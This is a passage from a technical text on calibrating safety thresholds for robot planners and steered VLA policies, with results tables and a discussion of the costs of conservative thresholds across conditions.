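Rahaman and colleagues built ten environments in which the other agents veered sideways by increasing amounts. They trained the diffusion model on five and tested on all ten, aiming for 90% coverage. When the car planned its whole path at the start, a threshold from one fixed set of calibration data led to frequent safety violations. Using synthetic data matched to the condition but no margin still led to some violations. With a margin, coverage met the target in all ten environments and the car was almost always safe.

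When the car replanned at every step, it collided less often, even where coverage fell short, because it could correct a bad forecast before reaching the other agent. A low collision rate under replanning is therefore weak evidence that the threshold was valid.

The five environments left out of training were close to the training ones. Four lay between two training environments, and the fifth was just outside the range. The method sets the margin for a condition with no real data by using data from the nearest known conditions, which assumes that forecast errors change smoothly between conditions. The label must also capture the change that matters. If the other agents began to brake suddenly without moving sideways any faster, the car would generate calibration data for the wrong condition.

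Speed also limits this approach. Planning alone took about 0.04 seconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors brought the total to as much as half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated car moves in steps of 0.125 seconds, so a new threshold could arrive several steps late.

### Calibrating on held-out perturbations

In the published experiments, calibrating over a wider range of conditions works best when the calibration set contains the same perturbations as the test. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) provides an example. It describes a system that changes a VLA policy's instructions during the task, which improves the policy without retraining it. If a robot has been told to sort two cubes and someone moves the green one, its instruction might become "put the green block in the blue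 bin".

Steering the robot with new instructions can also make it do worse. The system therefore predicts at the start of each attempt how much steering will help, and steers only if the predicted improvement reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Jeong and colleagues collected cases in which steering did harm, under visual changes and rewordings that they had not used to train the system. If new cases in which steering would do harm are exchangeable with these, then by the rank argument the system steers in at most a share α of them.

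The table compares the calibrated threshold, with α = 10%, to the simple rule of steering whenever the predicted improvement is not negative.

| | Simulation, simple rule | Simulation, calibrated | Real arm, simple rule | Real arm, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases in which it steered | 38.9% | 9.3% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Helpful cases in which it steered | 70.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
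| All cases in which it declined to steer | 43.4% | 57.7% | 9.7% | 24.7% |

The limit applies to harmful cases, not to the cases in which the system steers. The simulation figures imply that steering would do harm in about 44% of all cases. Of the cases in which the system did steer, the harmful share fell from about 30% to about 10%.

Refusing does little harm here because the robot, unlike the grocery arm, still attempts the task with its original instruction. In simulation, its success rate rose from 70.9% with constant steering to 75.0% with the simple rule and 76.0% with the calibrated one.

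The "held-out" perturbations were left out of training but used to set the threshold. Jeong and colleagues collected 20 calibration cases for each combination of task and perturbation, then tested on the same combinations. The real-arm percentages are consistent with 90 harmful attempts out of 360, which would be three combinations tested 30 times each. The fall from 61.1% to 2.2% is therefore good evidence that calibration can correct known problems, but it doesn't show what would happen under a new harmful combination. The paper limits its guarantee to perturbations that follow the calibration distribution.

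### The price of a wider range

Calibrating over a wider range makes a robot more cautious when conditions are good. In the force example, the threshold that works for all four noise strengths is 60% higher than the weakest noise requires. With this threshold, the arm executes 69% of its movements under the weakest noise, although it could safely execute 80%.

Using a separate threshold for each noise strength also divides the data, as it did for tasks. If the engineer splits 375 decisions equally among four noise strengths, each has about 94, and the permitted share of executed violations falls from 4.5% to 3.2%.

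Using the most cautious of several thresholds adds further caution, because each threshold depends partly on chance. If the four strengths were equally risky, a force threshold set from 94 cases would have an average error rate of about 4.2%, but the largest of four such thresholds would average only about 2.3%. The arm would then give up useful work to protect against differences in risk that do not exist.

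The number of conditions also grows quickly. Ten objects, four noise strengths and three kinds of lighting make 120 combinations, so setting a separate threshold for each at a 5% target would take at least 2,280 labelled decisions.

One very bad condition can make the largest threshold useless in every condition. If the engineer in the example adds a fault that raises the standard deviation to 5 newtons, the threshold becomes 9.8 newtons and the arm executes only 2% of its movements, even when the fault is absent. If the robot can recognise the fault, it is better for it to refuse to move in that condition and for the engineer to leave the condition out when calculating the common threshold.
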